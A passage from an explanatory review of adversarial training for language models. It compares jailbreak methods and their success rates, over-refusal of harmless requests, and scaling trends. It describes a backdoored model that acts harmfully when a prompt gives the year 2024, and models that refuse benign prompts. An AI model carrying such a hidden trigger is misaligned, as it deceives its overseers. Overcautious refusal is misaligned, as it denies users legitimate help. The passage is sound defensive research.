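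These figures come from only 40 harmful requests, so each success adds 2.5 percentage points. Results also vary greatly between research teams. When Xhonneux and colleagues tested the same published R2D2 model against the attack in which another model rewrites the request, they found a success rate of 60%, compared with 7.5% in *MixAT*. The large gaps within the table are therefore more informative than the exact scores.

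Sheshadri and colleagues found that training against activation attacks transferred well to other attacks. They trained Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, and tested it with direct requests and five types of attack. No type succeeded more than 6.8% of the time, while the highest rate after plain refusal training was 14.3%. But *MixAT* tested the published version with its own set of attacks, and for 40% of requests at least one attack worked.

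A model that resists the usual attacks can still fail against a new type. The best combined method in *MixAT* failed on 15% of requests with Llama 3. Hu and colleagues tested the same method on 100 requests with an additional attack, in which a second language model generates natural-sounding prompts to fit a harmful reply, and it failed on 77%. Models trained only on embedding attacks failed on 88%, and those trained only on activation attacks failed on 94%.

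Hu and colleagues then trained on such generated prompts and also perturbed their embeddings. This reduced the failure rate under all their attacks to 36% for Llama 3 and 18% for a larger model, Qwen2.5. However, the training prompts came from the same kind of generator as the hardest test attack, so the improvement against that attack doesn't show that the training protects against unseen attacks. Training on the generated prompts without perturbing embeddings gave little protection against an attack that tries many random variations of a request, which succeeded 88% of the time, but using both methods reduced its success rate to zero.

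Other recent results are more encouraging:

- Fu and colleagues found in 2025 that training on suffixes of one length can protect against suffixes whose length grows with its square, according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026).
- *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacking model and a defending model together, much like the nine rounds in Go. It then tested the defender with three established attacks that adapt to the model under test. Their success rates fell from 45.0%, 48.8% and 61.6% to 7.2%, 10.0% and 25.3%.

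The Go experiments used a harder test than the three established attacks on language models, because Tseng and colleagues trained a new opponent specifically against the finished program. The three attacks adapt their prompts but do not train a new attacking model.

### Refusing harmless requests

A language model that refuses too much is like an image classifier with excessive margins. The boundary around harmful requests has moved too far, so harmless requests fall inside it. After R2D2 training, Zephyr answered 33.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest, down from 98.8%. Hu and colleagues found that their method lowered the XSTest score from 66.0% to 46.4% for Llama 3 and from 74.8% to 46.4% for Qwen2.5.

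A more robust model does not always refuse more harmless requests. In the Zephyr comparison, the combined method without suffix search was far more robust than R2D2 and answered more than twice as many harmless requests. Adding suffix search made the model even more robust but cut the share of harmless requests it answered from 74.0% to 56.4%.

Xhonneux and colleagues traced some of R2D2's refusals to the style of its training data. The harmful examples were mostly blunt commands, so the model learned to refuse commands in general, even one asking for a story. It was more willing to answer polite requests, and its decision boundary let through some harmful ones.

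Standard tests can miss a model's refusals of ordinary questions. Many knowledge benchmarks leave out the formatting that marks a user's message in a chat, and a model may refuse only when that formatting is present. When Xhonneux and colleagues added it to 5,700 exam questions, the R2D2 model refused 308 and the original Zephyr refused none.

The share of harmless requests a model answers also depends on which requests are tested. Sheshadri and colleagues wrote their own, and their version of Llama 3 answered 99.8% of them. *MixAT* reports that the published model answered only 63.6% of XSTest, compared with 98.0% for the original. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) may help explain the difference. It found that refusals of harmless prompts were concentrated near the boundary, among prompts whose internal representations resembled those of harmful ones.

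*Safety for Whom?* (2026) points out that ordinary cross-entropy training, like adversarial training, can extend refusals beyond the harmful prompts. It measures the boundary with pairs of prompts on the same topic, one with a harmful purpose and one without.

Adding harmless training examples helps if they are close enough to the boundary. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) found that, in ordinary safety training, a general collection of harmless requests still left models refusing too often. Harmless examples built around words that also appear in harmful requests worked better, even in smaller numbers. For instance, "inject" and "drop" can sound dangerous but are routine in database programming. The newest methods measure unnecessary refusals alongside robustness. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026), for example, tests its activation-based training on harmless prompts that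 closely resemble harmful ones.

### Larger models and larger attacks

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) studied how these results change with model size, using models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights, mostly on classification tasks such as detecting spam. Each task has a correct answer that the attack leaves unchanged, so success is easier to measure than with jailbreaks.

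Larger models were not reliably more robust without adversarial training. Five rounds of training, each with 200 new attacked examples, reduced attack success rates on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and the rates later fell below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach the same robustness. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved, so adversarial training does not always make a language model worse at its task.

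Robustness transferred less well the more a new attack differed from the one used in training. Models trained against a strong suffix attack also resisted a weaker one. When the attacker inserted the adversarial text slightly before the end of the input, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. No model was reliably robust when the text came at the beginning.

Howe and colleagues also compared the computation available to each side. For a fixed model size, the attacker's computation needed to keep a 2% success rate grew roughly as

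$$C_{\text{attack}}\propto C_{\text{defence}}^{\,s},\qquad s<1$$

If s were 0.5, for example, an attacker could match a 100-fold increase in the defender's computation with a tenfold increase in their own. The attacker had this advantage at every size tested, and it was greater when the attack differed from the one used in training.

Larger models were harder to attack for a given amount of adversarial training. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this continues, but they are extrapolating from fairly small models and simple tasks. They also used the suffix search for training, and embedding attacks, which need less compute, might improve the defender's position sooner.

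### Failures that nobody has found yet

Some critics of adversarial training argue that it fixes only the failures developers can find. A model may pass every available test and still fail in ways nobody has tested for. Training might also create new weaknesses as it removes old ones.

Evidence from Go strongly supports the first part of this argument. KataGo learned to resist each known attack, but new opponents still found others. There is less support for the second part. One new attack gets KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rules then prevent it from recapturing. KataGo's developer found that older versions misjudged the same positions, so adversarial training probably did not create this weakness.

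Hidden behaviour in language models is a harder case for adversarial training. Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to behave harmfully when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, they found that adversarial training could strengthen this behaviour instead of removing it.

Developers may not need to find the exact input that causes a failure. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed a model's activations to bring out unwanted behaviour, then trained the model against it. This removed hidden behaviours more effectively than ordinary fine-tuning, without using any information about what triggered them. But it required a rough description of the unwanted behaviour, so it is less useful against failures that developers have not imagined.

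Another reply is to train on many more attacks. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of generated prompts for each harmful request from 1 to 16, the success rate of their hardest attack fell from 54% to 22%. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, since defending against each known attack takes little compute. They suggest perturbing the program's activations as one way to find attacks faster. In their experiment, however, nine rounds did not cover even the ring attacks.
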